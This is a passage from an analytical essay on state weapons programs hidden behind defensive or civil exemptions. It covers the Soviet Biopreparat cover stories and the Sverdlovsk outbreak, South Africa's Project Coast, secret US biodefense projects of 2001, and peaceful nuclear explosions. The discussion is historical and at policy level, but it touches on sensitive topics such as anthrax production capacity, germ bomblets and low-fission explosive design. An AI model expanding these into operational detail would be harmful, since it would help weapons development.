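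Problem 5 also supplied the weapons program with organisms and methods. The Defense Ministry set Problem 5's tasks, and generals headed it. Anti-plague researchers had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the military, whose analysts monitored the researchers' projects and requested whatever they wanted from them. From 1983 to 1990, an anti-plague institute in Volgograd provided two Biopreparat institutes with organisms and methods for work that led to weapons. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover story, but the defensive scientists, with the possible exception of some directors, were not told about Ferment.

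### The cover stories

The Soviet term for a cover story was a "legend", and according to CISSM, Biopreparat's institutes had two. The open legend, told to local people, was that the institute did civil research. About 15 percent of the work really was civil, to keep this story believable. The closed legend was that the institute worked on defense against biological weapons. If a regional official became curious about a nearby institute, its staff would tell him that the research was defensive and therefore secret. Scientists working with a dangerous virus could say they were developing a vaccine.

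Only people with a special "F" clearance officially knew that the program's purpose was offensive. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, later called Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Many more probably understood. Domaradskij scoffed that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for, and former employees have an obvious reason to say they didn't know.

Scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes learned that the BWC existed and heard the claim that the United States was breaking it, while those at Biopreparat say that nobody told them about the treaty. The party newspaper *Pravda* reported its entry into force but did not print Article I. The KGB, the state security service, gave briefings on the American threat but never produced evidence for it.

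Each institute had two KGB departments, which controlled its documents and communications. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and even the party leadership's papers referred to biological weapons as "Special Problems". By 1990 only four people in the leadership supposedly knew everything about the program, though officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all weapons development, presumably did too.

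The government also hid research that it could have defended openly. Soviet writers who argued that the country needed protection from germ weapons relied almost entirely on Western sources. From the 1960s the Gamaleya Institute collected Problem 5 research in more than 30 bound volumes, all stamped Top Secret, even those with articles that anyone could read elsewhere. In the mid-1990s one of the institute's senior scientists tried to declassify the parts on decontamination, but a general stopped him.

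Zilinskas finds this secrecy ironic, since international law allowed the defensive work. Anti-plague scientists published some studies, including some on plague vaccines, but Soviet journals never described such work as biological defense. A government that wanted to use the treaty's defensive allowance as cover abroad would have published its vaccine research, called it biodefense, and pointed to it when foreigners asked about a high-security laboratory.

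### Plants kept ready for war

The Soviet program included factories that could start making germ weapons when ordered. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such "mobilization" plants and estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year. The Congressional Research Service reports that Stepnogorsk alone could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. Two others, at Berdsk and Omutninsk, passed as chemical plants.

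The idle plants were latent capability on a very large scale, with a breakout time of months. They held no illegal stock to find, and Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers agents and weapons but does not mention production capacity. A foreigner who saw the fermenters would still have had to show what they were for, because a vaccine or pesticide factory might own similar ones. Equipment for filling bombs was harder to explain, and by 1986 the Soviet leadership was planning to destroy it.

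The Soviet Union kept stocks of biological agents as well as standby plants. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that it stockpiled hundreds of tons, and NTI reports that it produced tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox a year to maintain its stocks. Politburo documents confirm that stocks existed, because they record the leadership discussing their destruction. Leitenberg dates the start of that destruction to late 1989. The plants let the Soviet Union plan for a much larger war than these stocks could have supplied, but the stocks alone were a plain violation.

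### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and its official explanation

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages outside it. At least 77 people fell ill. NTI puts the deaths at 66 to 68, and the Congressional Research Service at no fewer than 68. The Defense Ministry ran the plant, which had no connection to Biopreparat's civilian front. The ministry later moved the plant's production to Stepnogorsk.

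Soviet authorities blamed infected meat and contact with sick animals. Western analysts doubted this because the reports they received suggested that the victims had inhaled the spores. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the BWC or destroying détente. In 1988 Soviet health officials traveled to the United States to present the natural explanation to scientists there.

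The Sverdlovsk institute's stated purpose was research on military hygiene, so Moscow had a better excuse available. It could have admitted to an accident in a defensive laboratory and called the deaths a tragedy rather than a violation. Instead, it gave an account in which there was no anthrax in the military compound at all. Admitting to an accident would probably have led to questions about how the small amounts of anthrax needed for defensive work could have killed people in villages outside the city.

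Documents show that the government still held to the story ten years later. According to Hoffman, officials reviewed the matter in December 1989 and chose to keep blaming natural causes. The following month the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information with the United States. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict all the earlier statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

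In 1992 Russia allowed a team of Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to visit Sverdlovsk. They examined the data, interviewed survivors and concluded that the spores had come from the military site. Most specialists now accept this. Because the finding does not depend on a defector's word, Sverdlovsk is one of the best-supported parts of the story.

### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

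In October 1989 a group from the US National Academy of Sciences met Soviet scientists at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Ovchinnikov had once directed the institute, and its current director says the government chose it as one of five Soviet academy institutes to carry out the secret decrees on biotechnology.

Pasechnik defected by walking into the British embassy in Paris and asking for asylum. Most accounts date this to October, although Zilinskas gives March. He described Biopreparat in detail to British intelligence, and the British shared his account with Washington. Both governments kept quiet about him. The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name him.

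Pasechnik's account persuaded British and American leaders to act, which what Kelly calls an impressive catalogue of earlier intelligence had not done. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for arms industries, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev that by 1985 the military had 12 "recipes" for biological weapons and the means to use them. The letter is strong evidence of an offensive program, because Zaikov supervised the program and was reporting to his own president. But Hoffman judges that the letter was selective and that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world.

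Alibek later recalled that when he brought a draft reply to the protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Officials then prepared an answer for Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, to give the US secretary of state, James Baker. A draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." The final version also offers visits to any site the Americans had named, and joint research on defense against biological weapons.

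British and American officials visited Biopreparat's four main research institutes in January 1991. The talks beforehand had covered details down to vaccinations and team size, which gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Kelly describes several of them.

- At Obolensk, the hosts kept the visitors out of aerosol test chambers and plague laboratories, saying that quarantine rules required it. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber for testing explosive release.
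- At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Officials could not properly explain why the virus was there or what a test chamber was for.
- In Leningrad, where Pasechnik had worked, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

The hosts could have called all of this defensive research, but in Kelly's account they did not, probably because they would then have had to explain why an organization that claimed to be civil was working for the military.

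The visitors found no conclusive proof, but they left more suspicious than when they arrived. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered. The teams also relied on that account to judge the answers they received. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, defected in 1992 and then confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

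Soviet officials made a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. They saw derelict bunkers and weapon-filling lines from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly regards this as an obvious attempt to match the Western charges. The claim was also easy to make because buildings and equipment left over from a closed program can look much like those of a program on standby.

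### Yeltsin's admission and the end of the inspections

Russian President Boris Yeltsin disclosed the program in early 1992 after pressure from Washington. In April he acknowledged that it had continued for some 20 years in violation of the treaty, and he ordered it closed. But he left in place the military officials who had run it, some of whom had advised him to continue it.

Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in September 1992 after further reports from defectors. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Leitenberg holds that Russia also committed to opening the Defense Ministry's sites. Kelly describes a narrower promise that left the procedure for military sites to later talks.

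The first test, that November, was a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute. British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong. In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams visited plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. At the three plants they saw large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, and space for weapon-filling lines. They could not inspect neighboring organizations at Berdsk and Omutninsk, because the rules treated property with a different legal owner as a separate site, and each extra site would have used up another visit.

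Russia insisted on visits in return. In 1994 its inspectors went to a US animal-disease laboratory, a vaccine company in Liverpool and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the inspectors in. Kelly believes that the reaction of Pfizer and the American drug industry contributed to the US decision to reject the BWC's verification protocol in 2001.

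The process then stalled over procedure. Russian negotiators wanted agreed definitions and rules before anyone could see a military site, and they asked for access to American medical laboratories overseas. Foreign inspectors never entered the Defense Ministry's institutes. According to the CISSM slides, the Russian military and arms officials wrecked the talks. Kelly also blames a lack of collective resolve. The process ended in April 1996 with an unanswered letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US secretary of state.

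### How much the exemption contributed

The defensive explanation certainly formed part of the cover, but it competed with several others.

| Date | Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s and 1980s | People living near the institutes | Civil research |
| 1970s and 1980s | Curious officials and some staff | Secret defensive work |
| 1975 | UN disarmament conference | There has never been an offensive program |
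| 1979 to 1992 | Governments asking about Sverdlovsk | Infected meat |
| From 1987 | Other members of the BWC | A purely defensive program |
| 1990 | US secretary of state | No weapons and no violation |
| January 1991 | British and American visitors | Farm research, salt grinding, quarantine |
| After Yeltsin's admission | BWC meetings | A purely defensive program |

The Soviet Union does not seem to have used the defensive explanation with foreign governments until October 1987, in its first yearly declaration under the BWC. By then it had been violating the treaty for twelve years. The declaration listed ten health ministry institutes, including the three that led Problem 5. The list was accurate in that the institutes did defensive work, but one of them, the Volgograd institute, was also helping Biopreparat with weapons at the time. CISSM describes the Soviet declarations of the Gorbachev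 years as lies because they presented the entire program as defensive.

The defensive story was more useful at home, where it explained the guards and the secrecy and gave scientists an honorable reason for their work. But the government did not need the BWC to tell this story. Problem 5 probably predates the BWC, and if Biopreparat's staff had never heard of the treaty, its wording cannot have reassured them. The use of civil institutions goes back further, to at least 1928, when the Soviet government ordered its health authorities to help with germ weapons.

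Biopreparat's main cover abroad was civil biotechnology, which the treaty also permits, as a peaceful purpose. No treaty could have removed that exemption, even if it counts in favor of the common claim, because the Soviet Union needed drugs and vaccines and had plague among its wild animals. A ban on all military biodefense would have taken away the closed legend and the supply of strains through Problem 5, but would not have affected Biopreparat's public identity.

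The absence of inspection mattered more. Western governments suspected a violation from 1979 at the latest, but for more than a decade they had no right to enter any building. The best evidence is a Politburo discussion in November 1986. Because the leadership expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country, it began to set a timetable for destroying its germ stocks and weapon-filling lines.

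The same plan, however, would have kept advanced research going, and research is the easiest activity to explain as peaceful, while stocks and filling lines are the hardest. The exemption would therefore have become more valuable to Moscow once inspections began, because Moscow would then have had to explain its work to inspectors. This happened to a lesser degree during the visits of the 1990s, because defectors provided much of the evidence showing which explanations were false.

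The other explanation for the program is that Soviet leaders thought the United States was cheating too. Many people in the program probably believed this, since the KGB repeatedly told them so. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. One Soviet theory was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work into universities and companies, which is close to what the Soviet Union was doing with Biopreparat. This theory was hard to disprove because some research was permitted.

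It is less clear that this belief caused the decision to expand. The American disinformation campaign continued until mid-1971, so it could have influenced the decision, but Leitenberg interviewed former officials and senior scientists and concluded that it had not. The surviving Central Committee papers never mention the campaign, but they were written too late to settle the matter. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American program had ended but may not have passed this on. Officials lower down could have been sincerely afraid while some at the top were being deliberately deceptive.

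The defensive exemption seems to have played only a minor part in hiding the program, and it became more useful after the program was exposed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have retracted Yeltsin's admission and maintain that the Soviet Union worked only on defense. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute describes the secret decrees of the 1970s and 1980s as programs for the country's "biosecurity". The Defense Ministry's three main biological institutes were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014, so outsiders could not check whether the research there was defensive.

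## Defensive programs in other countries

South Africa joined the BWC in 1975. In 1981 its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological program. The program's planners wanted protective equipment for soldiers, but also poisons for killing opponents of apartheid.

### Project Coast

The defensive reason for South Africa's program came from the war in Angola, where its troops faced an army with Cuban soldiers and Soviet weapons. Gould (2005), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, lists equipment to protect these troops among the program's aims. The other aims were new irritating and incapacitating agents, for use inside and outside the country, and covert assassination weapons. Burgess and Purkitt, who studied the program for a US Air Force institute, connect its growth with a perceived Soviet and Cuban threat, but also with protests and violence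 at home. Of these, only the fear of a foreign army's gas was a reason to develop masks and detectors.

Wouter Basson, a military doctor, led the program and reported to a military management committee. Much of the work took place in front companies, chiefly Delta G Scientific for chemicals and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology. They looked like private businesses, which hid their military customer, as Biopreparat's civil identity did. According to Bale's *South Africa Project Coast*, the military funded them through "private" bank accounts opened for the purpose. NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview* describes networks of front companies in South Africa and abroad that obtained materials.

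The companies also helped hide the program from the rest of the South African state. Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* describes the program as operating beyond ordinary political, military and financial controls. Bale thinks it may have had an unofficial chain of command alongside the official committee. A defensive purpose could justify the budget to the few people who knew about the program, but hardly anyone could check whether the work matched that purpose.

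The BWC's allowance for defense mattered only to the biological side of the program, because no treaty yet banned the possession of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, the year Gould gives for the program's end.

The program came to light after apartheid ended. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined apartheid-era abuses, investigated it in 1997 and 1998. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) provides an overview by two people who took part in the inquiry. Their later book draws on evidence from Basson's criminal trial. In April 2002 the High Court in Pretoria acquitted Basson of all the remaining charges, which included murder, fraud and drug trafficking. The verdict concerned his personal guilt and did not cast doubt on whether the program and its front companies had existed.

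The use of the program's poisons is less certain. Bale calls the development, testing and use of hard-to-trace poisons against enemies of the state the program's most characteristic feature. NTI reports that the program made small amounts of paraoxon, a chemical similar to the nerve gas sarin, but says only that a covert government unit is believed to have used such chemicals. Sources also differ on when the program ended. Rappert, Tandwa and Gould write in *Verification and Transparency* that it ran until 1995.

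### The American projects disclosed in 2001

The United States had openly given up its germ weapons, and nothing suggests that it rebuilt a stockpile. But on 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* disclosed three secret biodefense projects that resembled weapons work. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes the projects as follows:

| Project | Agency | Work | Defensive question |
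|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Rebuild a Soviet-designed germ bomblet and test it | How well does it spread germs? |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Buy parts for a small germ factory and build it covertly | Would anyone notice? |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Reproduce a modified anthrax strain from the Soviet program | Does the American vaccine still work? |

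Clear Vision reportedly used only a simulant, a harmless substitute for a germ, and Bacchus was designed to make one. The legal difficulty with Clear Vision was the bomblet, because Article I bans any number of weapons designed for hostile use. Jefferson involved a real germ and was meant to repeat Soviet work. The US Army's own medical research institute had earlier declined to do this because it might infringe the treaty. The Defense Department gave Jefferson final approval in mid-October 2001, after the press had exposed the project.

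The government argued that the projects were legal because their purpose was defensive. Officials called them "threat assessment", meaning tests of American defenses against what an enemy might have. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had made the same argument in the 1980s, saying that protective systems had to be challenged with "known or suspected Soviet agents". Several agencies reviewed Clear Vision and approved it as defensive, over the objections of a State Department legal adviser. The other two projects had no such review, and the National Security Council official responsible for biological weapons didn't know about them.

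Defenders of this kind of work say that testing a bulletproof vest requires a bullet. Leitenberg replies that bullets already exist and are legal. He also objects that "threat assessment" could justify any project with clear offensive potential. This objection is weaker against Clear Vision and Jefferson, which copied things Soviet scientists had already made, than against work on threats that nobody has yet created. In 2003 an American researcher altered a pox virus in a way that had earlier let a related virus overcome vaccination in mice. He said it was necessary to explore what terrorists might do, but Leitenberg thought terrorists were decades away from having such skills.

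Critics also said that Washington would have condemned the same projects in another country. A European official remarked that it "would be the first to point the finger". The government's own record is good evidence for this. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who directed the Army's institute, told Congress that the BWC clearly prohibited efforts to make germs more virulent, and he put work on ways of spreading them in the same category. The Defense Department had to clear his testimony in advance. By 2001 American agencies were doing or planning some of this work as defense.

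UN inspectors in Iraq treated the development of a spray device for jet aircraft as unquestionably part of a weapons program. In 2002 a US Army research center advertised for a contractor to develop and operate devices for spreading powders, liquids and microbes. The comparison is not exact, because Iraq had also produced and stored germs on a large scale, but an outsider who saw only the advertisement would not know whether the US was doing the same.

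The US government had also left relevant work out of its yearly BWC declarations. Around 1992, soon after the dispute over the explosive test chamber at Obolensk, the US Army began using two such chambers in Maryland, of 70 and 155 cubic meters, to study how explosions and other methods spread germs through the air. The United States did not declare these chambers or a third in Nevada. The verification protocol that it later rejected would have required countries to report any aerosol test chamber of 5 cubic meters or more.

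It also left out all the biodefense projects of the CIA and the Department of Energy. Leitenberg thinks officials were relying on a form that covers only facilities with "a substantial proportion" of their resources in biodefense. The CIA's involvement was particularly suspicious because of the revelation in 1975 that the agency had kept a collection of germs and toxins against presidential orders.

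Other governments said little. Germany and Australia defended the American program at the talks in Geneva, while Iran and China criticized it mildly. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure and drew attention away from it. Nobody has ruled on whether the projects broke the treaty.

### The German tularemia strain

A close examination of the bacteria undermined the Sunshine Project's charge against the German army. The Swedish tularemia strain carried two antibiotic-resistance genes. One was an incomplete leftover from earlier cloning and may no longer have worked. The other was on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that the bacteria easily lose, which also carried a gene for a glowing protein used as a marker. Growing the bacteria with the antibiotic left only those that still had the marker. The resistance was unstable, which would be a poor feature in a weapon.

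The group also argued that vaccine work has offensive uses, because an attacker would want to protect his own troops, and that samples of dangerous germs amounted to stocks. Leitenberg rejects both arguments, by which almost any country that prepares for disease would be guilty. The group also complained that research on botulinum toxin included details of large-scale production, but whether that was suspicious depended on why the laboratory needed them. Even after conceding that the army had no aggressive purpose, the group wanted the bacteria destroyed and vaccine development stopped.

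Technical detail doesn't always settle a dispute. Alibek alleged that Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, had combined parts of an encephalitis virus with the virus used in smallpox vaccine as practice for doing the same with smallpox. Vector replied that it had been looking for a better encephalitis vaccine. An American Army scientist did closely related vaccine research with the same encephalitis strain. Alibek said he knew the real purpose because he had been one of the program's directors when it planned the experiments. Leitenberg thinks these two claims alone can't resolve the matter. The German strain had a traceable and innocent history, whereas Vector's work came from a program that had lied about its purpose for years.

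Suspicion can also influence a broad survey of research. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 biotechnology projects that the US Defense Department funded between 1980 and 1986, and classed 86 as the most explicitly "offensive". They thought 51 of these could help create new germ weapons and 23 could help defeat vaccines. But they do not explain in their book how they judged this, and Leitenberg could not get a fuller account from them. A manager of the program would have answered that anyone who makes a vaccine must find out what can defeat it.

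### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it had found traces of a military biological program there funded by the US Defense Department. A Chinese spokesman supported the charge, and prominent American commentators repeated it, as Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) recounts.

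Part of the story was true. The United States had supported Ukrainian public-health and veterinary laboratories through a Defense Department program that grew out of efforts to secure what the Soviet weapons programs had left behind. Some of the laboratories held dangerous germs. The American lists of signs of a weapons plant include both military money and dangerous strains, but one would also expect to find both in a program to secure dangerous germs.

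Russia called a consultative meeting on the charge under Article V of the treaty, and members met in Geneva in September 2022. The United States and Ukraine rejected the charge, and the members could not agree on a finding. Russia then became the first state to complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and it proposed a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for the commission on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

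The vote showed that few governments found Russia's evidence persuasive. But it meant that no commission would visit the laboratories and report on them, so Russia could keep making the charge.

In June 2026, a press release from the office of the US intelligence director, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), announced evidence of past American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. On Ukraine, it warned that Russia might attack, seize or damage a laboratory containing dangerous germs, which is a safety concern and does not imply that anyone was making weapons. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found no reference in the declassified papers to 120 laboratories or to research that makes germs more dangerous. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense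 newsletter, said the release echoed Russian disinformation.

A week later Alexei Rtishchev, the general in charge of Russia's chemical and biological defense troops, called the papers further proof that Ukraine had violated the BWC. He said Russia would pursue the matter in international forums, Feshchuk reports in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии* on the Russian news site Vesti.

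### What the United States says about other countries

The BWC chapter of the US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) has sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program.

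The charge against China is more guarded. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report says the Chinese military continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024, and used AI in that work. It also repeats a complaint about what Beijing has failed to disclose. The newspaper says the report also raises concerns about research in Russia and Iran. The department has stated since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive program.

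All four governments deny having biological weapons programs. The denials are weak evidence by themselves, since the Soviet Union denied its program too. But research "with potential military applications" is also a weak basis for an accusation, because a Chinese official could describe Project Jefferson in the same words.

### Whether secrecy leads rivals to arm

Secrecy can prolong the security dilemma that Tucker described. A government that learns of a rival's secret test bomb may build one too, and hide it because the results would reveal weaknesses in its defenses. When the rival finds out, it sees a reason to continue its work.

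A rival's secrecy can also give an excuse to officials who already want a program. Leitenberg predicted that the growth of American biodefense would make it easier for other nations to justify secret programs. States may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that where biodefense and industry are closely linked, states may prefer strongly worded rules that require little intrusive openness.

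There is good evidence that defensive research causes suspicion, but much less evidence that this suspicion has caused any state to start a weapons program. Chinese officials appear to have believed that the United States kept an offensive program. In April 2001 Long Zhou, a senior arms control official in Beijing, said that defensive research "can easily be offensive". But such beliefs don't always depend on real American secrets. A member of a Chinese military institute accused the United States of keeping an offensive program and cited a statement attributed to a senior Pentagon official, which Leitenberg found to be a complete fabrication. Greater openness in Washington might not have prevented this accusation.

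In July 2002, R. V. Swamy, a senior official at India's military research organization, said that India had tested some biological and chemical agents. He said it needed small amounts to produce safeguards and that "no convention stops us from doing that". The United States had made much the same defensive argument, but there is no evidence that India was following its example or that the work was for weapons.

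The older cases are no more conclusive. Many people in the Soviet program believed the Americans were cheating, but that belief does not seem to have caused the decision to expand the program. South Africa's planners feared Soviet and Cuban forces in a war already under way, which is different from misreading a rival's vaccine research.

The dates also count against a strong version of the claim. Apart from the much older Soviet program, the state programs that Leitenberg regards as known or suspected seem to have begun in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The large American expansion came later. In March 2002 the US National Institutes of Health announced a $1.2 billion bioterrorism research program, more than three times what the United States had spent on defensive research against germ weapons from 1977 to 1986. Leitenberg thought it extremely probable that this expansion would renew other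 states' interest in germ weapons, but acknowledged that he could not yet have evidence. He names only one case of American alarm encouraging such interest, that of al-Qaeda, and he attributes it to public talk about the threat, not to secret laboratories.

Project Jefferson is the clearest example of one country's secrecy affecting another's research. In 2000 Russia promised to give the United States a sample of its antibiotic-resistant anthrax strain, then refused. Without the sample, the Americans could not test their vaccine against the Russian strain, so the Defense Department approved making its own modified strain. By 2004 there were signs that the CIA might want to repeat other Soviet experiments. The US government regarded Jefferson as defensive, but Russian officials would have had to rely on its assurance.

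## Peaceful nuclear explosions

A *peaceful nuclear explosion* is a nuclear explosion said to serve a civil purpose, such as excavation or gas extraction. Biodefense shares many methods with germ-weapons research, but the vaccines it produces can't be used as weapons, whereas a nuclear explosive built to dig a harbor could also destroy a city. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 130 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1988, and India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as one.

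### Why the device is the same

Bombs and civil nuclear explosives both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as plutonium, and many designs add fusion, the joining of light ones. Engineers adapt the design to its use. A warhead has to be light and rugged enough for a missile or an aircraft. A civil explosive can be heavy, but it should leave little radioactivity behind and may have to fit down a narrow drill hole. For one gas project, American designers made a 33-kiloton explosive (equal to 33,000 tons of TNT, about twice the force of the Hiroshima bomb) that was less than 20 centimeters wide. It produced very little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that would have contaminated the gas.

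Despite these differences, learning to design better civil explosives leads directly to better weapons, as Nordyke (1996) points out in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*. For example, an excavation charge should get most of its energy from fusion, because fission produces most of the fallout. A weapons laboratory can use what it learns from making such a charge. The designers can also test a new idea in a civil explosion without any special instruments, since they may be able to judge whether it worked from the size of the blast or from microscopic specks of debris. Foreign observers would learn much less, because they would not know what the designers were testing. Whatever its owner intends, a civil explosive is a working nuclear device, much as an AI agent built for study would be a working agent.

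A state that has set off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion has a working device, but it may still be years away from a weapon its armed forces can use. *The Imagined Arsenal* (Joshi, 2015) borrows a distinction between a device, which proves that an explosion will occur, and a weapon, which is a smaller and tougher version of the device. The armed forces must then fit the weapon to an aircraft or missile and train people to use it.

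### Plowshare and its Soviet counterpart

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civil uses for nuclear explosions. Early plans included digging harbors in Alaska and extracting oil from tar sands. For most of the 1960s the main goal was a sea-level canal through Central America to replace the Panama Canal. Nordyke lists eleven field experiments between 1961 and 1973. The largest, a 104-kiloton blast named Sedan, dug a large crater in the Nevada desert. Another 16 tests were for developing the explosives, nine of them to make a low-fission charge for digging.

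Support for the canal faded after a government commission finished studying it in 1970, and Plowshare's best remaining prospect was natural gas. In three experiments, explosions deep underground fractured dense rock and increased the flow of gas from it. Scientists calculated that the gas would expose its users to less than 1 percent of the radiation they already received from natural sources. But customers did not want gas that was radioactive at any level, and a worthwhile industry would have needed hundreds of such wells.

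The gas program would also have lost money. According to a fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), it had cost about $82 million by 1974, and 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 percent of that. Plowshare ended in fiscal year 1975 according to the fact sheet, and in 1977 according to Nordyke.

The Soviet program began in 1965 and carried out 122 explosions, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons. The first explosion, at 140 kilotons, created a lake in Kazakhstan, and the minister in charge of nuclear weapons was reportedly the first person to swim in it. Nordyke's figures and judgments are summarized below.

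| Use | Explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic surveys of the deep crust | 39 | Much data, mainly of scientific value |
| Underground storage, mostly in salt | 25 | Industry adopted it, but many salt cavities failed |
| Getting more oil and gas from wells | 21 | More output, but no industrial-scale use |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | Unlikely to compete with reactors |
| Digging canals, reservoirs and dams | 10 | The main canal project was abandoned |
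| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four wells closed, one attempt failed |
| Other | 9 | One to three trials of each |

Nordyke worked at the Livermore laboratory, which had led Plowshare, and he judges the Soviet results fairly favorably overall. He also acknowledges that the Soviet authorities published only a small part of their data. They seldom told people living nearby about the explosions, even when they set one off in a working coal mine in Ukraine. Gas escaped at 26 sites, mostly during later drilling or industrial use. Russia was left with more than 100 sites that will need permanent monitoring.

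Both governments had reasons for these programs besides canals and gas. In September 1958 Vasily Emelyanov, the chief Soviet delegate to a conference in Geneva, dismissed Plowshare as a "cover" for avoiding a ban on bomb tests. Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted Plowshare most strongly, did oppose a test ban. *Why underground nuclear tests can no longer be peaceful*, published by the Indian defense institute IDSA, cites a biographer's view that he used the economic argument so that testing could continue. Gilinsky (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, recalls a private briefing in 1964 at which Livermore's director said another reason for Plowshare was to make the public more comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could more easily use them in war. This is one man's memory of a conversation sixty years earlier, and the people who worked on the gas wells probably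 did not all think the same way, but it is evidence that at least one senior official had a military purpose in mind.

Some of the Soviet explosions are still hard to classify. Between 1976 and 1979, seven explosions in salt beds at Azgir, near the Caspian Sea, created caverns. Russia had not explained the caverns' purpose when Nordyke wrote. He thought the explosions could have been meant to create cavities for future use, to test weapons away from the usual site, or both. In March 1976 the Soviets also set off a 10-kiloton explosion inside an existing cavern there, which muffled the shock wave. A government could use the same method to hide a weapons test, but a Russian scientist told Nordyke that the aim had been to find out whether a second blast would enlarge a storage cavern without shaking nearby towns. Nordyke knew the size, depth and date of each explosion but could not be certain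 of its purpose.

### What the treaties allowed

The United States first asked for a civil exemption in 1958, in talks with Britain and the Soviet Union on ending nuclear tests. American weapons laboratories considered four ways of stopping a country from using the exemption to improve its weapons:

- let foreigners watch the explosion, and forbid instruments that measure how the device performs;
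- set aside a stock of existing devices before the ban takes effect, and use only those;
- have each side use the other's devices;
- open every device to inspection by the other nuclear powers.

Watching would not stop the designers from learning from the blast itself. The other three methods would probably have confined engineers to old designs, and Plowshare's planners wanted cleaner ones that did not exist yet. Soviet negotiators called any exemption a way of legalizing tests, but then said they could accept one if they received the blueprints, could inspect each device inside and out, and could carry out as many explosions as the West. In March 1961 the United States accepted full disclosure and inspection of the devices. The talks collapsed in January 1962, so nobody tried the arrangement.

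The simpler Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground explosions, civil or military, unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Calling an explosion civil therefore gave no legal advantage. The debris rule was a serious obstacle to canals, since blasting a trench throws radioactive dust into the air. American officials read the rule as forbidding debris abroad only if there was enough to prove that a recent test had caused it. Even so, the AEC's chairman told the Senate that digging a canal through Central America would require renegotiating the treaty.

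The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 treats civil nuclear explosives more strictly. For members without nuclear weapons, Article II extends the ban on such weapons to "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. Such a member would break the treaty by building a nuclear charge solely to dig a reservoir, just as if it had built a bomb. The five recognized nuclear powers are not bound by this rule and could continue to carry out civil nuclear explosions.

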